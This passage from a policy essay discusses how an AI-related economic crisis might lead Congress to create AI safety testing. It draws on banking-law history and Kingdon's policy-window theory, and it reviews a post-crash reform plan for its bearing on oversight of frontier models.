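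Congress can also create overseers in the rescue law itself. The October 2008 law created a special inspector general to look for fraud in the bank rescue, and he took office in December. The pandemic relief law of March 2020 did the same for some of its loans. These officials monitored how companies used public money, not the safety of their products. But a rescue law for AI companies could set up a testing office in the same way, and this might be the quickest way to create one.

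### Twenty-two months of AI progress

Dodd-Frank is a useful yardstick because the president and Congress both wanted a new law for most of the time it took. Researchers often measure AI progress by the length of the tasks that a system can complete, where length means the time a skilled person would need. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic both estimated that this length was doubling about every four months. Twenty-two months allow five and a half doublings:

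$$2^{22/4} = 2^{5.5} \approx 45$$

If the best AI system could complete a 16-hour task when a crisis began, the best one could complete a 720-hour task (18 weeks of full-time work for a person) by the time the president signed the law.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. METR's data from 2019 to 2025 gave about seven months, which would mean about 9-fold growth. In January 2026, METR estimated 89 days for the period since 2024, which would mean about 190-fold growth. Nobody knows whether any of these rates will continue.

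The measurements also have problems. METR considers its results unreliable for tasks longer than 16 hours because it has too few of them, so 720 hours is far beyond what it can measure. Its best-known figures also count a task as within reach if the system succeeds half the time. The AI Security Institute's estimate uses 80 percent, but an employee who failed at one project in five would still need a lot of supervision. Most of the tasks involve software and have clear right answers, unlike much office work. Being able to work 45 times as long also doesn't make a system 45 times as dangerous.

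The type of crisis matters too. An investment bust would probably slow progress, so the 45-fold figure fits a displacement slump better.

Even 9-fold growth would be a serious problem for a law that named particular tests or levels of capability. Congress would be regulating the models discussed at its hearings, but developers would have replaced those models several times by the time the law passed. Congress could instead let an agency choose the tests, as it usually does for technical subjects, but that takes longer. Dodd-Frank called for nearly 400 rules, and five years later agencies had finished fewer than two-thirds of them.

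### Regulators for whatever people blame

According to Maues's *Banking Act of 1933 (Glass-Steagall)*, many Americans in 1933 blamed Wall Street and the big bankers for the Depression. A Senate investigation of banks and brokers had embarrassed some of the most powerful people in finance. Congress responded with a law that brought all commercial banks under federal oversight for the first time, according to the FDIC's *The 1930's*. A year later, Congress created the SEC to police the stock market. After 2008, people blamed reckless mortgage lending, and Congress created a bureau to protect borrowers.

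The pandemic had no culprit that both parties could agree on, which may be one reason it produced no major regulator. But risky virus research, which some politicians blamed, did face new rules. In May 2025, five years after the outbreak, Trump signed an order restricting federal funding for it.

The Depression was also a jobs crisis, and Congress dealt with unemployment separately. In 1935 it created unemployment insurance and the National Labor Relations Board, which protects workers' right to organise. That year Roosevelt also set up the Works Progress Administration, which gave millions of people public jobs. The agency had a research project on how new machinery affected employment. Its staff counted the jobs that machines replaced but had no reason to ask whether the machines were safe.

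A jobs crisis caused by AI would probably lead to similar bodies. Congress might create an office to track AI layoffs, a fund for displaced workers and a tax to pay for it. Some such bills already exist. In November 2025, for example, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner proposed that large companies report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department.

Safety testing seems more likely to follow a crisis in which a model directly caused harm. If AI trading systems all sold at once and brought down a bank, for example, people would ask why nobody had tested them. But the resulting regulator might still be a financial one, responsible for trading systems and not for models that can design a pathogen.

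The Banking Act of 1933 suggests how AI safety provisions could get into a jobs law. Senator Carter Glass wanted to separate ordinary banking from dealing in shares, and he had opposed deposit insurance for years. But he needed the support of Henry Steagall, who chaired the House banking committee, and Steagall agreed only after an amendment added deposit insurance. The FDIC exists partly because of that bargain. A few members of Congress who cared about AI safety could make a similar one if a jobs bill needed their votes. It would be harder than in 1933, because Glass and Steagall at least both wanted to reform banks.

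### Why ready proposals win

Such a bargain works only if its supporters know what they want. This is one lesson of *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) by John Kingdon, the political scientist who distinguished bad conditions from problems that people expect someone to solve. He based the book on 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. He found that three things develop largely independently:

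- problems, which come to officials' attention through a crisis, a statistic or a complaint;
- proposals, which specialists discuss and revise for years, often before anyone in power is interested;
- politics, such as elections and changes in the public mood.

Occasionally all three come together, and for a short time Congress can pass a law that previously had no chance. Kingdon calls this a policy window. Legislators who have only a few months take a proposal that is already familiar, looks workable and has supporters ready to defend it. Those supporters may have designed it for another problem, since advocates often wait for a crisis they can attach a favourite idea to.

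Both banking crises fit this account. Members of Congress had been proposing deposit insurance since 1886, and Glass first introduced his bill in January 1932, more than a year before Roosevelt took office. Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, proposed an agency to protect borrowers in 2007, a year before Lehman failed.

Kingdon's theory is better at explaining laws afterwards than at predicting them, because once a law has passed, it is easy to see that a window was open. Having a bill ready improves its chances, but many ready proposals still fail for lack of votes, as the climate bill did in 2010.

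Congress could pick up at least two existing AI safety bills. The House bill on CAISSI has passed a committee unanimously, but it would mainly secure the centre's existence and authorize a larger budget. A stronger bill, which Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department and bar developers that refused to take part from releasing their most advanced systems. Both bills will lapse if they have not passed by the time the present Congress ends in January 2027, although members can reintroduce them.

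### A plan for after an AI crash

The most detailed plan for an investment bust is *After the AI Crash* (2026) by Asad Ramzanali, who directs AI and technology policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator. Much like Kingdon, he argues that Congress will hurry to find an agenda after a crash, and that reforms that take time to design will lose out. He considers Dodd-Frank a warning because Congress wrote it too quickly for proper debate and the largest banks are now bigger than before 2008. Twenty-two months is a long time in AI development, but he thinks it is too short to produce good legislation. The obvious solution is to prepare reforms before the crash.

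His paper has eight sets of proposals. The last column of the table is an assessment of how each might affect the safety of frontier models, which is not the paper's subject.

| Proposal | What the government would do | Possible effect on model safety |
|---|---|---|
| Financial engineering | Ban circular investment if it helped cause the crash; require companies to disclose data-centre debt; stop state and local subsidies | Could slow the next investment boom |
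| Fraud | Prosecute executives who broke existing law | None directly |
| Public cloud | Let federal research centres buy bankrupt data centres cheaply | Could give testers cheap computing power |
| Research | Fund useful AI research that companies abandon, for example in medicine or weather forecasting | Could include safety research, but the paper doesn't mention it |
| Workers | Expand unemployment benefits, remove work requirements for other aid, create public jobs for knowledge workers and limit surveillance at work | Could bring some engineers into government |
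| Separation | Bar companies that develop AI models from owning data centres or chip businesses | Would put an independent company in charge of each developer's computing power |
| Utility rules and a new agency | Make providers treat customers equally; require cloud companies to know who their customers are; create a digital regulator | Could show who is renting enough computing power to train a dangerous model |
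| Surveillance | Ban targeted advertising and prices or wages based on personal data | None directly |

None of the eight would require anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities. The new agency would deal with privacy, competition and transparency. The rule that cloud companies check their customers comes closest to a safety measure, but it takes up only a few words in a list of utility rules. Ramzanali mentions in his conclusion that terrorists could misuse AI tools for biological design, and says this and other possible crises need their own plans.

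The omission of safety testing is reasonable in a paper about over-investment. But the plan has begun to circulate among specialists, as Kingdon would expect of a serious proposal. The Regulatory Review's *Preparing for the AI Bubble* summarised its proposals, also without mentioning safety testing.

Some of the proposals would make oversight easier if Congress adapted them. Separating models from data centres is probably the most useful. Ramzanali wants this because a company that sells chips or computing power has a reason to subsidise the AI developers that buy them, which inflates the bubble. Separation would also make it harder for a developer to hide a large training run, because it would have to rent all its computing power. The government could require the cloud company to report the run and, in an emergency, order it to cut the developer off. At present Google can train a model on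 its own chips in its own data centres without any outside supplier knowing.

Breaking up some of the world's most valuable companies would be far harder than funding a test centre. The American government sued IBM in 1969 and dropped the case 13 years later, after a change of president, without breaking the company up. A safety measure that depended on a breakup could be delayed just as long.

Making testing one of the proposed digital regulator's duties would be simpler. The agency would have authority over AI companies anyway, and Congress could transfer CAISSI's staff to it instead of recruiting a second group of scarce experts. But an agency with so many duties might neglect testing, because its leaders would hear constantly from customers and competitors about prices and privacy, and rarely about a model that had not yet done harm.
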